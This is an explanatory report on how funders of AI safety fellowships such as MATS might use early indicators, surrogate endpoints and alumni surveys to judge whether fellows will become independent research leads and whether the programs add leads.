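# Early signs that AI safety researchers will become independent research leads

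## Why do funders need early signs of research leadership?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what its developers intend (alignment), try to work out what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), or test models for dangerous abilities. Governance researchers study the laws, standards and company policies that affect the same risks. The field is young and small, and researchers usually enter it through a fellowship, a fixed-term program, often about three months long, in which they do research under a mentor.

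MATS, formerly short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, runs a large fellowship program. It scheduled its summer 2026 program for 12 weeks, from June to August, and offered each fellow a mentor, a research manager, housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. GovAI's fellowships in AI governance also last three months, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. Some fellowships last longer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews what people in the field have published about hiring, and its author spent six months on the Astra Fellowship.

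Philanthropists pay for most AI safety work, partly in the hope of developing people who will go on to run their own research.

### What a research lead does

As a working definition, a research lead is a researcher who chooses the questions, secures the resources and directs other people's work on them. This leaves out many valuable people. Two alumni's career plans, from a survey by MATS (2024), illustrate the distinction. One was about to join another researcher's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some fault so that researchers can study it. The other was looking for a way to take neural networks apart into components, while also building a team and mentoring. Only the second was already doing a lead's work, though the first may have been the better scientist.

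Independence alone does not meet the definition either. In the same survey, 29% of respondents said they do alignment research independently. These researchers choose their own questions, but may live on short grants and direct nobody.

A skilled team member can do a good job of answering a question that someone else has judged worth asking. A research lead has to make that judgment, reject most of the candidate questions, narrow the chosen one to what the available people and computers can handle, and abandon it if it goes nowhere. The lead also has to persuade an employer or funder to pay for the work, then read other people's results closely enough to catch their mistakes.

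Junior researchers depend especially on supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, based on its author's own count, which was unpublished at the time. Most of them will need supervision for a while. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS concluded that a shortage of people who can supervise holds back junior hiring even where there is money for salaries.

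A rough calculation shows why the shortage of research leads does not resolve on its own. Let *p* be the share of graduates who eventually become leads, and *n* the number of juniors each lead brings on over a career. A field that trains its own leads and takes in the same number of graduates every year can absorb them all only if *p* × *n* is at least 1. If one graduate in twenty becomes a lead, each lead has to bring on twenty juniors. This is harder in a growing field, because the leads who could take on the graduates of 2026 had to come from the much smaller groups of graduates several years earlier. Fellowships meant to produce more leads also take up existing leads' time. MATS alone counts more than 100 mentors.

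Funders have alternatives to waiting for juniors to become research leads. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a research manager can look after a junior's progress without being a great researcher, so some of the supervision can come from people who never set a research agenda. Funders can also recruit experienced scientists from other fields, and the same review describes programs for senior people as more promising than additional programs for beginners. Both options compete with fellowships for the same money. A funder who renews a fellowship for juniors is betting, among other things, that some of them will become leads soon enough to matter.

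### When funders decide

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It directs much of the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Both organisations publish grant records, so anyone can check how often a fellowship has to ask for more money.

Funders awarded grants to MATS about twice a year. Open Philanthropy gave $1,538,000 for the third cohort in November 2022 and $1,240,840 for the fourth, apparently in June 2023. The next round, in November 2023, included a grant of $2,641,368 (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*). In June 2024, a single award of $3,382,029 covered two cohorts, as the title of Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* indicates. The seventh cohort received more money in December 2024 and again in March 2025, when $2,321,550 went to extensions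 of its fellows' projects (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*).

Other programs followed a different schedule. The table compares MATS with ERA, a summer fellowship in Chicago, PIBBSS and the ML4Good bootcamps. ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge, England, and its grants appear in the records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. PIBBSS is a fellowship for academics who study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. The entries for the other three programs come from Good Ventures, including *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* for the Chicago fellowship and *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* for PIBBSS.

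| Program | Dates of awards from this funder | Gap between awards | What the latest award in the list paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Apr 2022, Nov 2022, June 2023, Nov 2023, June 2024, Dec 2024, Mar 2025 | 3 to 7 months | Extensions for one cohort |
| ERA | Mar 2022, Jan 2023, Apr 2024, 2025 | 10 to 15 months, up to 2024 | Two fellowship programs and a conference |
| Chicago | June 2024, May 2025 | 11 months | A summer fellowship |
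| PIBBSS | Mar 2023, Apr 2025 | 25 months | A summer fellowship |
| ML4Good | Jan 2025, then a later award | Not stated | Two years of bootcamps |

"Yearly renewal" therefore describes ERA and Chicago fairly well, but other programs only loosely. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects offers grants of one to two years. Sometimes funders have no earlier record to go on. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship* describes a $350,000 grant for a single summer and at most 15 fellows, and mentions no earlier award. The gaps in the table may also be slightly misleading, because other donors can fund a program between two awards from the same source.

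Coefficient Giving's funding for MATS has grown a good deal. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists entries for Coefficient Giving totaling about $4.0 million for 2024, and a single payment of $11.8 million on July 23, 2025.

Funders have to make decisions when there is still little independent work to judge. The MATS fellows of summer 2026, for example, finished their 12-week program in August. In a typical cohort, about three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which for this cohort would end between late February and late August 2027. A funder who sets the next summer's budget in spring 2027 will be judging fellows who have mostly just left the program or are still in it, and many may still be working with their original mentor. Even a two-year grant that began with the cohort would come up for renewal only about a year after the last extensions end.

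### How long leadership takes

Funders could wait if research leads appeared quickly, and some do. The best-known case is Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which builds tests for the alignment and safety of AI models. He is a MATS alumnus and says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22, and Open Philanthropy was already supporting Apollo in June 2023, so Hobbhahn went from fellow to head of a funded organisation in at most about eighteen months.

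By January 2026, MATS listed Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs, as well as Apollo, among the organisations its alumni had co-founded. Open Philanthropy says Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how a model's training data and architecture determine how it generalises. The list appeared about four years after the first MATS program began, so if these founders did their fellowships first, they each co-founded an organisation within about four years of starting.

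Biomedicine is much slower. Even holders of career development awards, US government grants meant to help junior scientists become independent, commonly need years to win a first major grant of their own.

Apollo's speed may not be typical of AI safety, even though a small team with a few million dollars can start work in the field without a university's permission. A list of organisations that exist by a given date leaves out people who will first lead a group later, such as in 2030. Statisticians call this problem censoring, which means that too little time has passed to know someone's outcome. Founders are also a minority, around 10% of alumni by MATS's own estimate. Other future leads will rise inside companies and universities, where nobody announces a launch and the change from team member to lead may take several years. A quick founding also doesn't prove that the fellowship prepared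 the founder to lead, since a person who can start an organisation within months of a three-month program may have been nearly ready on arrival.

A funder who only counts new organisations at renewal time will see just the fastest and most visible research leads. For everyone else, the funder needs a leading indicator, something measurable soon after the program that is meant to predict whether they will become leads later.

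### The candidates

Programs and funders could look at several such indicators, and there is a reason to trust each of them:

- Selection scores. The people who choose fellows compare each applicant with many others, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports acceptance rates below 3% at many programs, so a high score already means beating a strong field.
- Mentors' ratings. A mentor has watched the fellow work for weeks and has seen the dead ends as well as the finished result.
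- First-author papers. In most machine-learning research the first author did the largest share of the work, and anybody can look the paper up.
- Work published apart from the mentor. It suggests that the fellow has ideas which do not depend on someone else's agenda.
- Mentoring and supervising others. A lead does this every week, so a former fellow who does it early is already practising the job.
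- Grants won. Someone with money to lose has read the former fellow's own plan and backed it.
- Retention, the share of former fellows still working in AI safety at a given date. People who have left the field will not lead research in it.

Three of the seven signs involve doing part of a research lead's job, as defined above. Work apart from the mentor is evidence of how well a fellow chooses questions, winning a grant is evidence of how well they secure resources, and supervising others is evidence of how well they direct people. The other four signs are weaker evidence. A first-author paper may show only that the fellow carried out a mentor's idea very well, and hiring managers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does good work under close supervision. Retention is weaker still, because a field can keep nearly all of its fellows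 and promote very few.

### Who will lead, and did the program add leads?

A funder who asks for "evidence of research leadership" may want to know which fellows will become research leads, or whether the program produced more leads than there would have been without it. People often offer the same numbers for both questions, but a measure that is good for one can be worthless for the other.

Predicting which fellows will become research leads is different from knowing how many became leads because of the program. Suppose sixty people go through a fellowship, and at the end the mentors correctly name the six who will later become leads. If five of those six would have become leads anyway, through a doctorate or a job at an AI company, the program added one lead, and the funder could not have learned this from the mentors' list.

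A program can also succeed when early signs fail to predict who will become a lead. Suppose only two of the sixty would have become leads without the program, so it added four, but nobody had identified those four as likely leads. Every rating and publication count would then look useless as a forecast, even though the program had done what its funder paid for.

Anyone choosing which fellows get an extension, or a first grant of their own, needs to know who will lead. The March 2025 award for extensions funded that kind of choice, although a program that extends about three quarters of its fellows is not very selective. Deciding whether a fellowship should run again instead requires knowing what the program adds, so the funder has to form some view of what the same people would have done without it.

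Hobbhahn's remark about Apollo is a claim of this second kind about one person. Alumni made similar claims in a 2024 MATS survey, where 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Unlike a count of papers, these answers address what the program added. But they are former fellows' guesses about what would have happened otherwise, only 46% of alumni filled in the survey, and "possibly" is a weak claim.

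## When can an early measure stand in for a later outcome?

A funder can use an early sign to identify future leads or to estimate how many leads a program added. Identifying future leads is simpler, and the arithmetic for it already exists in medicine, where diagnostic tests are used to identify which patients have a disease.

### One hundred fellows and one sign

In a hypothetical cohort of 100 fellows, 10 eventually become research leads. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that reaches the outcome, is therefore 10%. An early sign, such as a first-author paper, appears in 70% of the future leads and 20% of everyone else, so 7 of the 10 future leads and 18 of the other 90 fellows have it. Of those 25 fellows, 7, or 28%, become leads.

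This sign is useful. Without it, a funder would estimate that every fellow has a 10% chance of becoming a lead. With it, the estimate is 28% for the 25 flagged fellows (7 become leads) and 4% for the 75 unflagged fellows (3 become leads). Still, 18 of the 25 flagged fellows don't become leads.

If the sign catches 70% of future leads, a flagged fellow does not necessarily have a 70% chance of leading. People may confuse these two probabilities, as they do with medical tests. According to *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, about 86% of patients with prostate cancer test positive on the PSA blood test, but a positive result does not make cancer almost certain.

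The 28% also depends heavily on the base rate, *b*. The share of flagged fellows who become leads is 0.7*b* / (0.7*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)).

| Base rate | Fellows flagged, per 100 | Flagged fellows who become leads | Unflagged fellows who become leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 | 7% | 1% |
| 5% | 22 or 23 | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 25 | 28% | 4% |
| 20% | 30 | 47% | 9% |
| 30% | 35 | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 45 | 78% | 27% |

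The sign is equally good in every row, but its hit rate, the share of people showing the sign who go on to become leads, depends on the base rate. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the medical example of a test that detects 90% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people. About 82% of its positive results are correct where half the population is ill, but only 19% are correct where one person in twenty is ill. So a funder can't compare two signs by their hit rates in two programs unless the programs have similar base rates.

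It is unclear which row applies to an AI safety fellowship. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni are founders, and leads inside companies and universities would add to that share. A stricter definition of a lead lowers the base rate and produces more false alarms.

The 70% and the 20% may not be fixed either. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats such figures as stable properties of a test but notes that in practice they can vary with the population. This probably matters more for fellowships than for blood tests, since a first-author paper is easier to get in some research areas than in others.

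### AUC, hazard ratio, censoring and range restriction

Researchers often summarise a predictor in a single number, such as the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen person with a disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a mentor scores five fellows. The two who later become leads scored 9 and 6, and the other three scored 7, 5 and 3. There are six ways to pair a lead with a non-lead, and the lead has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

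The sign in the 100-fellow example has an AUC of 0.75. If one future lead and one other fellow are picked at random, the chance that only the lead has the sign is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The chance of a tie, where both or neither have it, is 0.38, and a tie counts as half, which adds 0.19. The calculation doesn't use the base rate, so the AUC is 0.75 in every row of the table, whether 7% or 78% of flagged fellows become leads. A funder who knows only the AUC therefore can't tell how many of the flagged fellows will become leads.

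A hazard ratio measures how many times faster one group reaches an outcome than another at any given moment. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives an example of six smokers and six non-smokers in a one-year study. One person in each group dies, the smoker after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. One other person in each group drops out of contact after six months. The same share of each group died, but the smokers were observed for a total of 5 years and the non-smokers for 5.5. The death rates are therefore 0.20 and 0.18 per person-year, so the smokers died about 1.1 times as fast.

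An early measure can have a hazard ratio of 2 and still be poor at distinguishing leads from everyone else. Suppose that, among former fellows who are not yet leads, 4% of those with a paper become leads each year, compared with 2% of those without one. If each group starts with 100 people, about 18 of the published group and 10 of the others are leads after five years. Having a paper then predicts who is a lead with an AUC of only 0.59. After thirty years the numbers would be 71 and 45, which is well short of double, although the hazard ratio is still 2. Analysts commonly assume that the ratio stays constant over time, as *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data* explains, but that would be wrong for a fellowship that only gave people a head start.

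The two people who dropped out of contact are censored, because nobody knows their outcome, and so are most of the recent fellows. Of the 25 flagged fellows discussed earlier, 7 will eventually lead. If only 2 of those 7 have done so two years after the program, an analyst who treats everybody else as a failure will report a hit rate of 8% instead of 28% and count five future leads as false alarms. Counting each person only for the time observed, as in the smoking example, avoids that mistake, but it can't show what happens after observation stops.

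Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers observe only people who already score high. Suppose an applicant's chance of becoming a lead is 1% with a selection score of 1, 2% with a score of 2, and so on up to 10% with a score of 10. The score matters a lot across all applicants. But a program that admits only 9s and 10s can only compare a 9% chance with a 10% chance, and that difference is too small to detect in a cohort of normal size.

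Many AI safety programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and selection this strict can make the correlation between selection scores and later success much weaker among fellows than among applicants. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among fellows divided by the standard deviation among applicants, then the correlation among fellows is *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). Suppose that scores and later success both follow bell curves, and the program takes exactly the top 3% by score. Then *u* is about 0.35, and a correlation of 0.5 among applicants shrinks to about 0.2 among fellows. So a weak correlation among fellows is poor evidence that the scores failed to predict success among applicants.

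### Why predicting people is not enough to judge a program

Even if a sign gets through all of this and predicts who will lead, judging programs by how much they increase it can go badly wrong, as it has when cancer researchers tried the equivalent.

Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drug treatment before surgery. If the drugs have cleared the tumour by the time of the operation, the patient has had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response relapsed, died or had a similar setback at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on these setbacks, explaining about 3% of the variation across trials (*R*² = 0.03, confidence interval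 0 to 0.25).

Buyse and colleagues explain how both results can be true, and each of their explanations has a counterpart in fellowships:

- A treatment can affect survival by a route that has nothing to do with the tumour's response, such as toxicity. A fellowship could likewise get people papers while putting them off research.
- Patients with milder disease are more likely both to respond and to live long, whatever the treatment does. An able and well-connected fellow is more likely both to publish and to lead.
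- Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which evens out survival. Buyse and colleagues think this is arguably the most important reason. In research the bias may run the other way, since a fellow with a paper may find it easier to get an extension or a job.

Early measures can sometimes stand in for later outcomes. In HER2-positive breast cancer, a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival, after Buyse and colleagues excluded one outlying trial. Using the earlier measure saves a lot of time, because it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

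A link between an early measure and a later outcome may hold in one period but not in the next. In 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, from a time when patients had only one family of second-line drugs, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that such a link can weaken as patients get more choice of treatments after progression. AI safety fellows who finish in 2026 also have different options from those who finished in 2022.

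### Prentice's criterion

The classic definition of a surrogate comes from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He reserved the word for an early measure that meets a strict condition: a test of whether the treatment affects the measure must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. To make this checkable, he proposed a working criterion:

λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*))

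Here *x* is the treatment a person received, and *S*(*t*) is their record on the early measure up to time *t*. λ is the hazard, the rate at which people who have not yet reached the outcome do so at time *t*. The equation means that once you know someone's record on the early measure, knowing their treatment doesn't improve a forecast of their outcome. For papers to meet this condition, former fellows and comparable non-fellows with the same publication record must become leads at the same rate.

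Prentice also requires that the measure carry some information about the outcome, that is, λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)) ≠ λ(*t*). Otherwise a treatment could greatly change the measure without affecting the outcome. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the working criterion is equivalent to the definition only for yes-or-no outcomes.

On this definition, whether a measure is a surrogate for an outcome depends on what is being compared. Prentice gives the example of smoking history, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programs but would be useless when comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease. Similarly, papers might be a fair basis for comparing two styles of mentoring but a bad one for comparing a research fellowship with an incubator for founders.

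Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using early measures in place of later outcomes. He cites a large heart-disease trial, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths.

A valid surrogate is still useful because early events are usually more common than late ones. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports simulated cancer screening trials in which diagnosis at an advanced stage was a valid surrogate for death. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancer and a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. A single trial can therefore show an effect on a good surrogate and none on the outcome by chance. Similarly, if one cohort of researchers produced more papers than another but no more independent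 leads, that would not prove that papers are worthless as an early sign.

### The surrogate index

One early measure will rarely capture everything that a program does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into a single forecast of the long-term outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find an older group of people for whom you know the early measures *S*, the eventual outcome *Y* and some background characteristics *X* from before the program. You don't need to know who in this group took part in anything.
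2. Use this group to fit a model that predicts *Y* from *S* and *X*. The prediction, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], is the surrogate index.
3. Take a new group, some of whom went through the program, and use their early measures and background to calculate a predicted outcome *Ŷ* for each person.
4. Subtract the average *Ŷ* of the people outside the program from the average *Ŷ* of those inside it. If nobody assigned places at random, first reweight the two groups so that their backgrounds match.

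The simplest estimate of a program's effect on the later outcome multiplies its effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the model, then adds the results. Suppose that in older cohorts each first-author paper is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of becoming a lead, and each grant with a 15-point higher chance. A program that adds half a paper and a tenth of a grant per fellow would then raise that chance by 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.5 points, or three or four more leads per 100 fellows.

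The forecast matches the program's true average effect if three assumptions hold. In the formulas, *W* shows whether a person was in the program, *P* shows whether they belong to the old or new group, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

Unconfoundedness requires that, among new people with the same background, being in the program is as good as random: *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, where 0 and 1 mark a person's results without and with the program. Every background must also include people both inside and outside the program. A fellowship that admits strictly by score breaks this second requirement, because no rejected applicant has the same score as a fellow.

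Surrogacy, which is Prentice's idea again, requires that *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. Among new people with the same early measures and background, those in the program and those outside it must have the same chance of becoming research leads, so the program's whole effect has to run through the measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this isn't enough, because an unobserved factor such as talent could drive both the early measures and the outcome. The model would then attribute talent's effect to papers and overestimate what a program achieves by adding papers.

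Comparability requires that people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of outcomes, whether they are in the old group or the new one: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. Athey and colleagues say earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. On average over those years, the program raised the share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

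Athey and colleagues then set aside the long-term Riverside results and tried to recover them. Their older group was 13,725 people from three other California sites. They used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt as the surrogates, and compared the index with a naive forecast that assumes the early effect on employment will last.

| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
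|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true nine-year effect on employment, 6.4 percentage points. The naive forecast was nearly double that because it didn't account for the early jump in employment fading. The index did similarly well on earnings, estimating a gain of $239 a quarter when the true effect was $249.

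The result is impressive, but not all of its assumptions held. Athey and colleagues had the nine-year data, so they could check them. Surrogacy failed badly with one quarter of data but passed with six, when knowing whether someone was in the program no longer detectably improved the forecast. Comparability failed at six quarters, with a gap of 1.1 points between Riverside and the other sites (*t* = −3.0). The index may still have worked because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when you subtract one group's average from the other's.

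These checks required the nine-year data, and the estimates depend mostly on the assumptions. If Athey and colleagues drop the surrogacy assumption but keep the others, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

GAIN was also a favorable case for using surrogates. The outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, and the surrogates included employment in the first six of those quarters, so they already contained part of the outcome. Early and later employment are also the same kind of thing, whereas publishing a paper differs in kind from leading research.

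Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports conclusions from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. They agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made at two weeks would have matched one made at two months 95% of the time. The experts also found that the short-term version of an outcome is often hard to beat as a surrogate for the long-term version.

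That last finding helps less when the outcome is a rare, one-off event, such as a travel booking (Sigerson and colleagues' example) or becoming a research lead. The experts also expected bias in any index built from observational records instead of experiments, and a funder of fellowships is likely to have only observational records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, observational methods sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong. The experts agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate index without at least some long-run experiments.

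### The mentor's paper

A made-up fellowship shows how the method fails. In the older records, 50 of 100 fellows wrote a paper, and 10 of those 50 became leads. None of the other 50 became leads. The model therefore estimates a 20% chance of becoming a lead for fellows with a paper and 0% for fellows without one.

Suppose the program now tries a new format that puts every fellow on a mentor's paper, and it assigns 100 fellows to each format by lottery. The old format again yields 50 papers and 10 leads. The new one yields 100 papers, so the index predicts 20 leads. But the new format also produces 10 leads, because running experiments for someone else's project didn't teach the fellows to choose questions or direct people.

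The surrogacy assumption failed because the format still predicts who becomes a lead after you know who has a paper. Among fellows with a paper, 20% of those in the old format became leads, compared with 10% in the new one. Prentice's criterion fails for the same reason. The lottery ensured unconfoundedness.

Comparability fails here too, because fellows with papers were more likely to become leads in the old records than in the new study. But the forecast would be wrong even if comparability held. Suppose the old records had contained the same mix of both formats, so that 20 of 150 fellows with papers became leads. The index would then predict 6.7 leads for the old format and 13.3 for the new one, a doubling that would not occur.

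Whether someone has a paper is also now useless for choosing people, because everyone in the new format has one. The measure's AUC within that group is therefore 0.5. This happened without anyone cheating or even rewarding papers, though both can also spoil a measure.

A second measure can help. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks and is fooled by clickbait, and they suggest also recording how long people stay on the website. Suppose the fellowship's records also include work published without the mentor, that 25 of every 100 fellows in each format have such work, and that all 10 leads come from those 25. The model would give these fellows a 40% chance of becoming leads and everyone else 0%, and would correctly predict 10 leads for both formats. This works only as long as the program doesn't find a way to give fellows such publications too.

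### What an indicator has to pass

For choosing people, such as fellows who might get an extension, an early sign has to pass three tests:

- Researchers recorded the sign before the outcome, and followed people for long enough that slow starters had time to become leads.
- It separates future leads from other people among those already admitted to a program, and not only among all applicants.
- At a realistic base rate, flagged and unflagged fellows differ enough in their chances to change a decision.

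For judging a program, the sign has to pass four more:

- The program raised it compared with what similar people achieved without the program.
- People with the same sign have the same prospects whether or not they went through the program.
- The link between the sign and leadership, which may come from older cohorts or from another science, still holds for the fellows in question.
- Across several programs, those that raise the sign more also add more leads.

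## What do AI safety programs track, and what does staying in the field show?

Fellowship programs seldom report how many of their alumni lead research. They usually report how many stay in the field, and how informative that figure is depends on which alumni a program counted, how it found them and how soon after the fellowship it checked.

### MATS's surveys and claims

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, the last of which took place in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, and 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. Informal work counted as publishing, and the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers.

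The survey had a 46% response rate, so about 85 alumni did not answer, and the 78% of respondents who worked on alignment were about 56 people. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, so the true share was probably below 78%.

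MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The breakdown comes from an unsigned web page, one of a set of analyses of how MATS selects fellows. Its tables cover only the 106 respondents from the fourth program onwards, which leaves out the alumni who have had the most time to become leads.

The written takeaways don't match the tables. According to the takeaways, 50% to 80% or more of each cohort's respondents work at an AI safety organisation, but the table gives 83% to 100%. The takeaways also rank new skills below connections and a stronger résumé among the benefits alumni credited to MATS, but in the table skills come first, with 32 respondents, ahead of résumé (30) and connections (24). The figures below come from the tables, with neighbouring cohorts pooled because some had as few as four respondents.

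| Program | Respondents | At an AI safety organisation | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth | 20 | 90% | 85% | 50% | 90% |
| Sixth and seventh | 53 | 96% | 74% | 36% | 45% |
| Eighth | 33 | 97% | 36% | 18% | 21% |
| All | 106 | 95% | 64% | 33% | 46% |

Publications, conference papers and funding are more common among people who left the program longer ago, as one would expect. Retention isn't, and it is already 97% for the eighth program, whose fellows had only just finished or were still taking part when MATS asked them. A fellow on a funded extension presumably counts as being at an AI safety organisation, so the share is high before the job market could lower it.

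Another column on the web page puts between 50% and 100% of each cohort at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. That column would have to overlap almost entirely with the one for AI safety organisations. It is unclear what the author counted, so the column is best ignored.

The 95% is also about 15 points higher than the figure MATS was advertising at about the same time. In its 2025 call for applicants to the ninth program, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% of that group had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. The gap suggests how much self-selection among respondents inflates a survey's result. The web page also presents the survey figure as an upper bound.

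In its next announcement, for the summer 2026 program, MATS counted 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni worked in safety or security, without limiting this to people who had graduated before 2025. In spring 2026 MATS had 527 alumni, and it again limited its employment figure to people who had graduated before 2025.

By August 2026, MATS had 631 alumni, and the figure, now measured among those who graduated before 2026, had dropped to 75%. MATS gave no method and no split by year, so earlier alumni may have left the field, or 2025 graduates may have been slower to find work in it. If 250 people graduated before 2025 and 200 during 2025, and 80% of the older group were still in the field, an overall 75% would mean that only 69% of the newer group were. A funder would want to know which explanation is right, and MATS could answer that with one more line in the announcement.

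### Does anyone count research leads?

None of these MATS figures measures how many people become independent research leads. The co-founder figure comes closest, but a co-founder may run the finances rather than lead research, and the figure leaves out research leads at universities and companies. The 2025 survey tables cover type of employer but not role.

MATS has names for three types of people in AI safety research, which its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, discussed in a January 2026 episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. "Connectors" define new research agendas and often found organisations, "Iterators" develop those agendas through experiments, and "Amplifiers" help research teams grow. Connectors choose research questions, as a lead does, and Amplifiers may do some of a lead's work of directing people. A count of alumni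 by type would be more useful to a funder than any of the percentages above.

Kidd also wrote that MATS's most important results, including placements in leading roles at AI safety organisations, typically come 6 to 18 months after the program. If he is right, MATS could already count how many of the people who finished before about April 2025 have become leads. He gave no data for the estimate, and "leading role" may be a looser term than "research lead".

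His estimate appeared in the discussion below Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of what 17 programs publish about their own results. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, included MATS, Astra, ERA, PIBBSS, LASR Labs, SPAR and Anthropic's fellows program, but not GovAI or Pivotal. Two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had set its outcome measures before a cohort began, and none had compared its fellows with rejected applicants or any other group.

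Thomas-Walters does not report a count of research leads from any of the programs, though she was auditing methods and not looking for one. She found mostly placement rates. LASR's claim that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. Talos, a fellowship that focuses on placing people in jobs, gave the counts behind its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

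The largest funder may know more than the published record shows. In the same discussion, Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. Smaller donors have to rely on promotional material.

### Clay's dataset

In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to check fellows' careers from outside the programs. He searched LinkedIn for people who had done one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos, and compiled 647 profiles, which he estimates cover between a third and a half of all alumni. He classified their jobs using AI tools and his own judgement, and concluded that about 80% now work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He did this quickly and warns against treating the result as conclusive.

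His 80% matches MATS's figure, but this only mildly supports either one, because the people he couldn't find may differ from the people he could. He found 218 MATS fellows when MATS claimed 446. A reader of his post suggested that some of the missing people may have left the field and stopped mentioning the fellowship, and that others may be senior enough to have removed it so that fewer strangers write to them. The reader thought the first explanation was more likely. If the 228 missing fellows had a retention rate of 60%, for example, the rate for all 446 would be about 70%.

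The other group matters more for finding leads. Established researchers have little reason to list a three-month fellowship from years ago, so searching LinkedIn for fellowships could miss the people a funder most wants to find. Starting from a program's own alumni list avoids this problem. MATS appears to have done this at some point, since its staff said after the 2024 survey that they were looking up where each alumnus had ended up.

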